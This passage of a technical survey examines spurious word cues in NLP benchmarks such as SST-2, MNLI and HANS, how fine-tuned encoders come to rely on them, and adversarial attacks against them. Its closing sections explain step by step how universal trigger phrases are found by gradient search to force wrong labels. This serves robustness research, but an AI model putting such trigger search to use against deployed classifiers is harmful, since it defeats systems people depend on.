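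$$p(x)=\frac f2+\frac{f(1-r)}{2}+\frac{fr}{2}\,p(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x)=\frac{f(2-r)}{2-fr}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For every positive item with the word, the worker keeps $1-r$ negative ones on average, so the positive share is $1/(1+(1-r))$. This share is 50% without any bias, two thirds if the worker rejects half of the negative items with the word, and 100% if the worker rejects all of them.

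In a dataset with $n$ occurrences of the word, the observed share varies around this value. The variance of a share is $p(1-p)/n$, which here gives

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2-r}\left(1-\frac{1}{2-r}\right)=\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}.$$

Gardner and colleagues print the variance with the whole fraction $(1-r)/(2-r)^2$ squared, apparently by mistake. With $r=0$, their version gives $1/(16n)$, while their z-statistic correctly uses $1/(4n)$. The slip does not affect their argument, because the variance shrinks as $n$ grows in either case.

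More data from the same process makes the observed share more precise, but the share still converges to $1/(2-r)$ rather than 50%, so the bias becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows. The expected $z$, which is the expected gap divided by the standard error, is about $\sqrt n\,r/(2-r)$. If workers reject 10% of the negative items with a certain word, the positive share is 52.6%. The expected $z$ is then 0.5 with 100 occurrences, which is too small to notice, and 5.3 with 10,000, which is enough to pass the strict threshold. Gardner and colleagues saw the same trend in SNLI, where a random 24% sample had far fewer words above the threshold than the full dataset.

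The model represents any process that makes a word rarer with one label than it should be, and isn't meant to describe how workers think. The bias can go away only if that process changes. Hiring more workers helps if their habits differ, because their biases then partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with habits they all share, such as those picked up from the same example in the instructions.

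Another option is to edit existing items and label them again. Under strong assumptions about independence, Gardner and colleagues show that editing removes a word's bias if the label changes in half of the edited items that contain it. If the label changes every time, a word that the editor leaves in place has a positive share of $1-1/(2-r)$, which reverses the bias. They checked this on two sets of edited data. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the label changed in 43% of cases for the median word, and almost all words in the edited questions had label shares close to chance. In the IMDb dataset of long film reviews, the editors changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

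### Whether "amazing" is a spurious cue

The sentences in SST-2 come from film reviews, and nobody wrote them to fit a label. If "amazing" predicts a positive label, it does so mainly because reviewers use the word to praise films.

Gardner and colleagues nevertheless count it as spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so that $p(y \mid x)$ is the same for every label, and they argue that all complex language tasks should meet this condition. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and works out the sentiment from the whole. In their view, the correlation in film reviews is better evidence of how often people use the word than of whether a program understands it. They accept that a classifier can benefit from the correlation if the goal is only to sort reviews, but they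 object to using such data as evidence of understanding.

The definition fits SST-2 poorly because training fragments such as "low budget" contain hardly any context that could change a word's meaning. SST-2 could satisfy the definition only if it left out such fragments or balanced every sentiment word with negated uses.

Gardner and colleagues also make an exception in a second analysis, which looks at whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. They treat each pair of verb and preposition as a feature. For "have" and "of", the answer is almost always the same, but they do not call this an artefact because English grammar nearly dictates it. A strong link between a simple feature and a label can therefore be a fact about the language, and this might also be true of the link between "amazing" and its label.

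Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that two properties should be distinguished. A word is informative if it helps to predict the label, and the label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would not change the label. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive restaurant reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" usually preserves the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. A group of reviewers could also plausibly dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein regards a cue like "pizza" as the real threat, because it is informative even though the label does not depend on it.

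A toy grammar shows how each kind of cue arises. Its first step sets the food and sentiment of a review. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, while negative pizza reviews and positive sushi reviews each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes this cue.

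The adjectives are harder to make uninformative. In the second step, a positive sentence either uses a positive adjective ("is delicious"), with probability $\beta_+$, or negates a negative one ("isn't disappointing"). A negative sentence either uses a negative adjective without negation, with probability $\beta_-$, or negates a positive one. If both probabilities are 0.9 and the labels are equally common, a positive adjective indicates a positive sentence 90% of the time, although nobody has introduced any bias. The adjectives are uninformative only if $\beta_+=1-\beta_-$, and the negations only if $\beta_+=\beta_-$. Both conditions hold only when the two probabilities are one half, so people would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". A larger grammar would have to satisfy even more conditions like these.

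Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real data is informative to some degree, and that researchers can tell which cues are dangerous only if they know the task. For film reviews, this includes knowing that an actor's identity should not by itself change the sentiment of a sentence, even if some actors tend to appear in better films.

This criterion has a drawback, which Eisenstein acknowledges. Removing "not" from a sentence reverses its sentiment, as replacing "great" does, so the criterion treats the two words alike. In MNLI, too, deleting "not" from a contradiction will often change the label. "Not" is therefore a legitimate cue by Eisenstein's test, although it was one of the first words that researchers identified as an artefact. The mistake in that case is the rule that a hypothesis with "not" must be a contradiction, whatever the premise. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural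 Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that have no effect on the label from features that affect it but do not determine it on their own. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks, and that a model should not learn to ignore it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner and colleagues' premise that any word can mislead a model, but argue that it implies too much. In their four-item training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the definition of a competency problem. A model can still memorise the four pairs. It will then misclassify "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it can only guess on "good" alone.

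To prevent this, dataset makers would have to balance pairs of words as well, then groups of three, and so on. But if every combination is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the dataset contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt there is a useful point in between. They also think full balancing would be undesirable, because readers rely on default meanings when the context is incomplete. A person who hears only that a film was amazing will reasonably assume the speaker liked it.

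This is a strong argument against balancing as a solution, but a weaker one against Gardner and colleagues' account of the problem. A test set can usefully include many items in which "amazing" is misleading, even if no dataset could balance every phrase. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers use the word "spurious", starting with 65 papers, and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Most researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held for new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it could do harm. In an ordinary film review, "amazing" passes most of these tests, whereas "Spielberg" fails on relevance and would also fail on new data if Spielberg made a bad film.

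In a universal trigger, a genuine sentiment word can be as dangerous as a word that predicts the label by accident. An attacker can put "amazing" in front of a negative review, where it no longer reflects the review's sentiment. This supports Gardner and colleagues' broad view of what makes a model vulnerable. But "amazing" is a label cue and not an artefact, so a successful trigger made of sentiment words would not show that flaws in SST-2 caused the model's vulnerability.

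### Looking for the accidental words

Three teams have tried to automatically separate spurious cues like "Spielberg" from genuine ones like "amazing". Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a cue genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. They used 10,662 labelled sentences from film reviews, the collection on which the Stanford Sentiment Treebank is based, rather than SST-2 itself. With a simple classifier, they found 366 words strongly associated with a label. Some spurious words had more weight than genuine ones. For example, the name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal counted more heavily towards a negative label than "failure" did.

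The team then estimated the effect of each word in the way that medical researchers estimate the effect of a treatment without running an experiment, by comparing similar cases. For every sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, they took up to five words on either side and used BERT to find the most similar context $s^*$ without $w$. The average difference between the labels, which are 1 for positive and −1 for negative, is the treatment effect:

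$$\tau_w=\frac1N\sum_{s\ni w}\left(y_s-y_{s^*}\right).$$

The phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence. Its closest match has "rare" in place of "refreshing" and comes from a negative sentence, which counts as evidence that "refreshing" matters. "Under the direction of spielberg" and its match, "under the direction of kevin", both come from positive sentences, which suggests that the name makes no difference.

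Good matches are often missing, and some spurious words had nearly the same treatment effects as genuine ones. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on 264 words that people had labelled spurious or genuine, using both match quality and treatment effect as inputs. It ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one 77.6% of the time. A version trained on words from Kindle book reviews did so 74.1% of the time. It correctly gave "spielberg", "russian", "culture" and "cinema" a high probability of being spurious, but its results for "unique" and "ages" did not match the human labels.

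Longer reviews give further evidence that names can act as cues. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched IMDb for phrases that predict the label. One group of names, including Steven Seagal and the director Uwe Boll, occurred in 174 training reviews, of which 95.5% were negative. Another group, including James Stewart and Walter Matthau, occurred in 751 reviews, of which 88.6% were positive. The search grouped these names because they occurred mostly with one label, so the percentages partly reflect the selection. It also found ratings such as "4/10", which are harder to classify as spurious or not because a rating openly states the reviewer's opinion, but a program that uses only the rating has not understood the review.

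In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) took a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 and used its attention scores, which indicate how strongly it draws on each word, to list the words that seemed to matter most. "Terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating" ranked highest. They then used the same model to score words in Yelp's business reviews, and looked for words that ranked high on SST-2 but low on Yelp. This comparison is meant to separate words like "great", which are useful in any review, from those like a director's name, which are useful only in film reviews.

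This comparison also picks out genuine words that mainly suit films, such as "ambitious". In a third step, the team therefore replaced each candidate with synonyms. If the model's accuracy hardly changed, they assumed the word was genuine and dropped it from the candidates. The remaining words that human judges confirmed as shortcuts include "recycled", "seal", "sitcom", "longest", "fallen" and "qualities".

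Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied how fine-tuning changes a model's representation of a word. They gave RoBERTa one word at a time and found its neighbours, the words with the most similar representations. Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" were mostly words that look like it, including "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "iceberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite", "lasting" and "remarkable". In SST-2, 92% of the occurrences of "spielberg" are positive, and the model had evidently learned to represent the name like a word of praise.

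The team turned this into a score by comparing a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. A reference model gives each neighbour a probability of being positive, and the score is the average change in that probability. A word like "excellent" should score low because its neighbours were already positive before fine-tuning. The reference model should be free of the bias being measured. No such model was available for SST-2, so Chew and colleagues used the fine-tuned model itself, which may have the same errors they were looking for. The confirmed words were "allow", "void", "default", "sleeps", "not", "problem", "taste" and "bottom".

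Both teams had three people judge each of the highest-ranked words. The table shows the share of SST-2 words that the judges accepted as spurious.

| Method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues: attention only | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| with comparison to Yelp | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| with comparison and synonyms | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Chew and colleagues: neighbours | 60% | 50% | 53% |

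SST-2 contains accidental cues, but the top row suggests that the words BERT relies on most are nearly all sentiment words. By contrast, on Amazon reviews of kitchen products, the judges rejected 78% of the top 50 words as indicators of sentiment at the same stage, and many of the confirmed shortcuts were names of brands and utensils.

The neighbour method's higher precision is weaker evidence than it appears, because the figures come from separate rounds of judging and the two published lists of confirmed words have no word in common. Several of the words the judges accepted as spurious are also doubtful. "Problem" and "void" have negative meanings, and "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. Annotators who saw "recycled" in a film review might reasonably have read it as a criticism. The judges of Wang, Yang and colleagues' words agreed fairly well, with a correlation score of 0.72,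 but their agreement does not make clear what the question meant.

Removing the confirmed words had little effect on how accurately SST-2 models classified other kinds of review. When Wang, Yang and colleagues masked these words during training, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen reviews and fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews. Wang and Culotta found larger effects with their simpler classifier because they looked separately at sentences in which a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence about Spielberg. Removing the spurious words improved performance on these sentences by up to 20%, but reduced it by about as much on sentences where the words had pointed to the right label.

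*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) started with the strongest statistical cues in SST-2 and tested whether BERT used them. A language model proposed patterns, and statistical tests on a sample of the training data selected ten, all of them lists of sentiment words. Five occurred often enough to test on BERT, and another language model rewrote items to remove each pattern while keeping the label. BERT's probability for the associated label fell by 0.26 percentage points on average, and none of the five changes was statistically significant. On MNLI, the same procedure found that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns.

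Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result because reviewers use sentiment words to express the label. They also say that models have learned to ignore these cues, but the result does not show this. A rewritten review that has to stay positive will usually replace "superb" with other praise, which BERT can rely on instead. The experiment covered only one model and one training run, and its patterns were unlikely to include a name as rare as Spielberg's. Testing whether BERT gives "superb" too much weight would require keeping the word and changing the sentiment around it, as in "a superb cast wasted on a dull script".

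## How fine-tuned models come to rely on the cues

A label cue in the training data does harm only if a model relies on it, and models trained on the same data can differ in whether they do. When Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote MNLI items to remove cues, they found that BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this is a measure of what the crowdworkers wrote, and a model may not have learned this association.

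A high hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a model given both sentences relies on the cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, reaches 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. It concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a model that reads both sentences may label the same items correctly by comparing them. A direct test of reliance uses inputs in which the cue is misleading or is the only information available.

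### Why training favours simple cues

Fine-tuning minimises the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct label's score has a magnitude proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that label. The gradient is therefore ten times as large for an item with $p=0.5$ as for one with $p=0.95$.

Suppose a cue appears in every item of a two-label dataset and predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. A model that uses only this cue does best by giving the indicated label a probability of 0.95. Its average penalty is then about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing, a reduction of about 70%. Most of the remaining penalty comes from the 5% of items on which the cue is wrong, and only these items strongly push the model to learn something harder, such as comparing the two sentences. Training also adjusts the model toward a frequent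 cue more often than toward a rare one, and learning a cue that can be detected from one word takes less adjustment than learning to compare two sentences.

Gardner and colleagues use the idea of sensitivity to give another reason why models learn simple rules. A rule is sensitive if changing a single feature of the input often changes the answer. Language tasks are sensitive because a single "not" can reverse a label. But there are so many possible sentences that a dataset rarely contains two items that differ in only one word, so an insensitive rule can fit the training data perfectly. If the training method is biased towards simple rules, and simple rules tend to be insensitive, the model will learn an insensitive rule. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is informal.

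Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out the competition between cues and real evidence in a simplified linear model. Each item has a core feature, which represents the real evidence, and several cues. The core feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and cue $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$, independently of the others once the label is fixed. With unlimited data, logistic regression weights the features so that their contributions to the prediction are

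$$s_c=\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_j=\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

If the core feature is right and all the cues are misleading, the model gets the item right only if $s_c>\sum_j s_j$. A core feature that is right 95% of the time contributes 2.94, and a cue that is right 80% of the time contributes 1.39. The core feature outweighs two such cues (2.77) but not three (4.16). This matters for SNLI and MNLI, which have many cues, most of them weak.

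In that case the cues help on data of the same kind, because the core feature is sometimes wrong. Alavi also considers training data in which the core feature and the cue are both always right, so the model could ignore the cue and still label every training item correctly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, still produces a model that uses the cue. With enough training, the weights approach the solution that separates the two labels by the widest margin, and using both features gives a wider margin than using one. If the core feature has size $a$ and the cue has size $b$, they contribute $a^2$ and $b^2$ to the total. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, an item with a misleading cue gets a total of $1-4=-3$ and is misclassified.

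A single counterexample in the training data changes this result. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ of the core feature and the cue must then satisfy both

$$aw_c+bw_s\ge 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad aw_c-bw_s\ge 1,$$

and the smallest weights that do so are $w_c=1/a$ and $w_s=0$, so the model drops the cue. But the same reasoning works in reverse. If the cue is always right and one item has a core feature that contradicts its label, the model drops the core feature. In Alavi's simulation, one such item among 1,000 brought accuracy on items with misleading cues down to zero after 873 training steps.

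These exact results don't carry over to BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, because MNLI contains counterexamples and doubtful labels, and BERT learns its own features. But they suggest that a strong, easily detected cue can lead a model to neglect better evidence, and that a few unusual examples can have a large effect.

### What a single word does to a prediction

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had learned word cues by giving them one word at a time. They used ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a GLUE inference task with about 2,500 training items. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics with the 50 words with the lowest, using only words that occurred at least 20 times in the dataset. The z-statistic measures how far the share of a word's examples that carry the label departs from chance. They entered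 each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the model's two probabilities for the label.

On SNLI, the average probability was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to RTE having about a hundredth as much data, which fits their account of how cues emerge. But the two models also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

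A shift of this size alone would rarely overturn a confident prediction. But the high-scoring words include common ones such as "for" and "there", which are only slightly associated with a label, and their effects could add up over a sentence. Gardner and colleagues caution that single-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the words in context. With one sentence missing, the model also has nothing to compare, so even a model that normally compares the sentences might rely on word frequencies instead.

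### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, avoided this problem by testing models on complete sentence pairs. Their test set, HANS, targets three rules that a model could learn from MNLI:

- **Lexical overlap:** predict entailment if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
- **Subsequence:** predict entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
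- **Constituent:** predict entailment if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. For each rule, HANS has five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. The nouns and verbs were chosen so that all the sentences would be plausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

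The table shows a pair on which each rule fails, how often the rule is right when it applies in MNLI's training data, and how BERT did on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Rule | Premise and hypothesis (not entailed) | Right in MNLI | BERT, entailments | BERT, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 of 2,419 (89%) | 95% | 16% |
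| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 1,274 of 1,346 (95%) | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 1,004 of 1,062 (95%) | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set. Of the three older networks in the study, two classified 1% to 3% of the non-entailments correctly. The third, SPINN, which also takes each sentence's grammatical structure as input, classified 2% to 11% correctly.

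MNLI's counterexamples do even less to discourage the lexical overlap rule than their number suggests. Of the 261 pairs that violate the rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation, and keep using the overlap rule for other pairs.

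Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they were about as accurate on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT's errors, by contrast, were almost all on non-entailments. For example, it never recognised that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". Yet other tests had shown that the same version of BERT can tell subjects from objects, at least well enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had the necessary grammar but that training on MNLI did too little to make it apply that grammar. When they added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, BERT got essentially all of HANS right.

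### Learning from a few counterexamples

Later models did better on HANS without added items. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI for up to 20 passes and averaged the results of five runs for each.

| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
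| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to counterexamples in MNLI rather than to the variety of text in pre-training. They counted 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, less than 0.2% of the training data. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably with a stricter rule for matching words.) Tu and colleagues then removed more and more of MNLI's non-entailments, starting with those whose word overlap was highest. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, whereas removing the same number of random items had no such effect. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models did no better than guessing.

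Pre-training therefore seems to help a model learn from rare counterexamples, but the model still seems to need them. However, the experiment does not isolate the 727 items, because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 items, most of which have only partial overlap.

The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on how hard they are. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Quora Question Pairs, GLUE's task of recognising duplicate questions. Its training data contain 247 pairs that use the same words but are not duplicates. On a test set of such pairs, the best model, RoBERTa-base, scored 42.6%. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs. HANS's counterexamples are unusually easy to learn because they follow short, repetitive templates, while the question pairs have longer and more complex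 sentences.

Rare examples also take longer to learn. In Tu and colleagues' runs, BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the training data, while its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. The penalty on non-entailments with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that BERT does significantly better on HANS after more than ten passes. But when Rajaee and colleagues extended fine-tuning from 3 passes to 20, BERT improved only from 63.9% to 65.8% and RoBERTa went from 73.3% to 73.0%, changes no larger than the variation between runs. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levels off may leave a model more dependent on overlap, but further training does not reliably reduce that dependence.

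Rajaee and colleagues also question how much the counterexamples matter. They trained a fine-tuned BERT for a second round on about 66,000 difficult MNLI items, which raised its HANS score to 73.8%. When they left the 782 non-entailments with full overlap out of this second round, the score fell only to 71.7%. However, BERT had already seen those 782 items in the first round, so the result is compatible with Tu and colleagues' finding.

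### Equal on MNLI, unequal elsewhere

How much a model relies on overlap also depends on chance. Two fine-tuning runs on the same data differ in the random starting weights of the output layer and in the order of the training items. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the better and worse models lie in separate basins of the training loss. Small improvements to a model in one basin will therefore not usually move it to the other.

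D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also varied pre-training. They took five copies of BERT-large that differed only in the random seed used in pre-training, and fine-tuned each of them 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on matched items stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. On HANS and most of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues (described below), accuracy varied much more, and the five pre-trained copies differed systematically even after fine-tuning.

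A model's rank on MNLI was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. The correlation between MNLI and the tests with spelling errors was higher, at 0.40 and 0.43. The tests also correlated weakly with each other. The correlation between HANS and a test that lowers word overlap was only 0.2, so a model that resists one form of overlap bias does not necessarily resist another.

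D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the data and training procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models results. They contrast it with cases where the most accurate model has to use a spurious cue, like the first case in Alavi's theory. If MNLI were purely such a case, all 100 models should have had much the same weaknesses. The differences suggest that a model can rely less on overlap without losing accuracy on MNLI, but that ordinary testing will not identify such a model. They also mean that a stress test or an attack on one fine-tuned copy gives only limited information about other copies of the same model.

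### Fixed phrases that lower accuracy

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, in effect wrote an input-agnostic attack by hand, a year before Wallace and colleagues used gradients to search for universal triggers. They added a tautology, a statement that is always true, to every item in MNLI's development set. This adds no information, so the correct label stays the same. The table gives the average accuracy of six pre-BERT networks on the matched items, with the lowest and highest scores.

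| Added text | Where | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.5% | 63.5–74.2% |
| "and true is true" | end of hypothesis | 53.3% | 47.2–58.3% |
| "and false is not true" | end of hypothesis | 47.2% | 39.5–52.4% |
| "and true is true", five times | end of premise | 52.8% | 48.0–63.7% |

Human annotators did much better than the models. In a sample, their labels matched the original ones for 91% of the items with the first phrase and 85% of those with the long premise.

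The added phrases mostly caused models to answer "neutral" wrongly, and Naik and colleagues found no increase in the number of items wrongly labelled as contradictions. With "and true is true", for example, wrong "neutral" answers made up 83.2% of a BiLSTM's errors, compared with 38.5% on the original items. The results therefore don't support the idea that "and false is not true" works by triggering "not", one of MNLI's best-known cues for contradiction. That phrase also lowers accuracy by only six points more than "and true is true", which lowers it by 17 without containing "not".

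Naik and colleagues attribute this to a loss of word overlap. If a hypothesis has eight different words and all of them occur in the premise, its overlap is 1. Adding "and true is true" brings in three new words and can lower the overlap to 8/11, or 0.73. A model that has learned to expect high overlap in entailments is then more likely to answer "neutral". The reverse happened when they replaced a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Overlap stayed high, no model scored above 36.4%, and on average 86.4% of the errors were wrong "entailment" answers.

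Word overlap cannot easily explain the result of the long-premise test, however. Accuracy fell by almost 18 points, even though adding words to the premise does not reduce the share of hypothesis words that occur in it. All six networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, so the 20 irrelevant words may obscure the rest of the premise. A fixed phrase can lower accuracy by exploiting an artefact, such as the link between overlap and entailment, or because the model handles unfamiliar text badly.

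Retraining the BiLSTM on a distracting phrase helped it only with that phrase. When Naik and colleagues retrained it with copies of the training items that had "and false is not true" added at the end, its accuracy on the test with the same phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When the test used "green is not red" instead, the retrained model scored 49.0%.

### Adversarial GLUE and current encoders

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues tested larger pre-trained models with attacks that include the same tautologies. The 2021 scores below are for models fine-tuned on the ordinary GLUE training data.

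| Model | SST-2 | MNLI, matched | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 33.0% | 28.7% | 39.8% |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.6% | 14.6% | 57.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.5% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| T5-large | 60.6% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 66.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 57.9% | 58.4% | 57.9% |

Most of the changes are not directly connected with artefacts. Programs altered the words or sentence structure of each input separately in 66% of the SST-2 items, 59% of the MNLI items and 63% of the QNLI items. Another 21% to 23% of the items contain distractions that do not depend on the input, either the tautologies or random web addresses and user names. BERT-large scored 24.2% on items with these distractions across four tasks, and RoBERTa-large scored 41.9%.

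The filtering also shows that an attack's raw success rate can be misleading, because it can include many cases in which the correct label is no longer clear. On SST-2, the automatic attacks changed an average of 63.5% of correct predictions, but only 6.5% after Wang, Xu and colleagues had discarded unsuitable items. They state in their abstract that around 90% of the altered texts changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their breakdown shows that 60% to 80% failed earlier, because they did not fool the other models or changed too many words. Most of the rest failed human evaluation.

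In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found that encoders fine-tuned on MNLI were still biased towards word overlap and negation. Retraining to counter these cues raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points. However, RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for contradiction that influenced BERT. If that difference holds across training runs, a trigger built from words such as "never" could work on BERT but fail on RoBERTa, even though both were trained on the same MNLI items.

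## How a universal trigger is found

Wallace and colleagues search for triggers using a trained model, some labelled inputs and the label the attacker wants. They use no list of known cues and no word counts from the training data, so if the trigger words are artefacts, the search found them through the model's behaviour. Later methods change what the search is meant to disturb, what data it needs or which words it may use, and these choices affect what can be learned about artefacts from a trigger.

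### The objective and the search

The attacker picks a target label $\tilde y$, such as "negative", and collects inputs with another label, such as positive reviews. The best trigger $t$ of a given length is the one with the lowest expected loss for the target label:

$$t^*=\arg\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p(\tilde y\mid t\oplus x)\right].$$

The search for a trigger uses the same loss as fine-tuning, but it replaces the right label with the wrong one and changes the trigger words instead of the model's weights.

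A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word triggers, far too many to test. Wallace and colleagues therefore improve a starting string step by step:

1. Put "the the the" in front of every input in a batch.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding (word vector) of each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if any other word in the vocabulary stood there. Keep the most promising candidates, 20 per position for sentiment and 40 for SNLI.
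4. Going from left to right, try out the candidates, measure the actual loss on the batch and keep the best.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

The estimate in step 3 comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who developed it to find single-character changes that make a model misclassify news texts. If $e$ is the current word's embedding and $e'$ a candidate's, then

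$$\Delta L\approx (e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}L.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model provide the gradient, and estimating each candidate's effect then takes only a few multiplications. Testing every word at every position would mean running the model on the batch 30,000 times for a three-word trigger and 10,000 words, but with the estimates 60 runs are enough.

Beam search extends step 4 by keeping several partial triggers at once instead of only the best one. Wallace and colleagues found that this helped little or not at all in classification, so they kept only one. Trying more candidates per position helped a great deal, so the estimate is evidently good enough to shortlist candidates but not to pick the best one.

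Longer triggers are more effective but easier to notice. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered the sentiment model's accuracy to 46%, a three-word trigger to 29% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The search may not find the best trigger of a given length, but runs from different starting points ended with similar losses, which Wallace and colleagues take as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

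Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tested how much the gradient contributes by comparing the gradient search with the most damaging of 256 random word sequences. They attacked an LSTM, from the same family as the Bi-LSTM, trained on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The best three random words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 49.2%, while the gradient search lowered it to 18.9%. On SNLI's entailments, random words lowered accuracy almost as much as the gradient search.

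### A worked example

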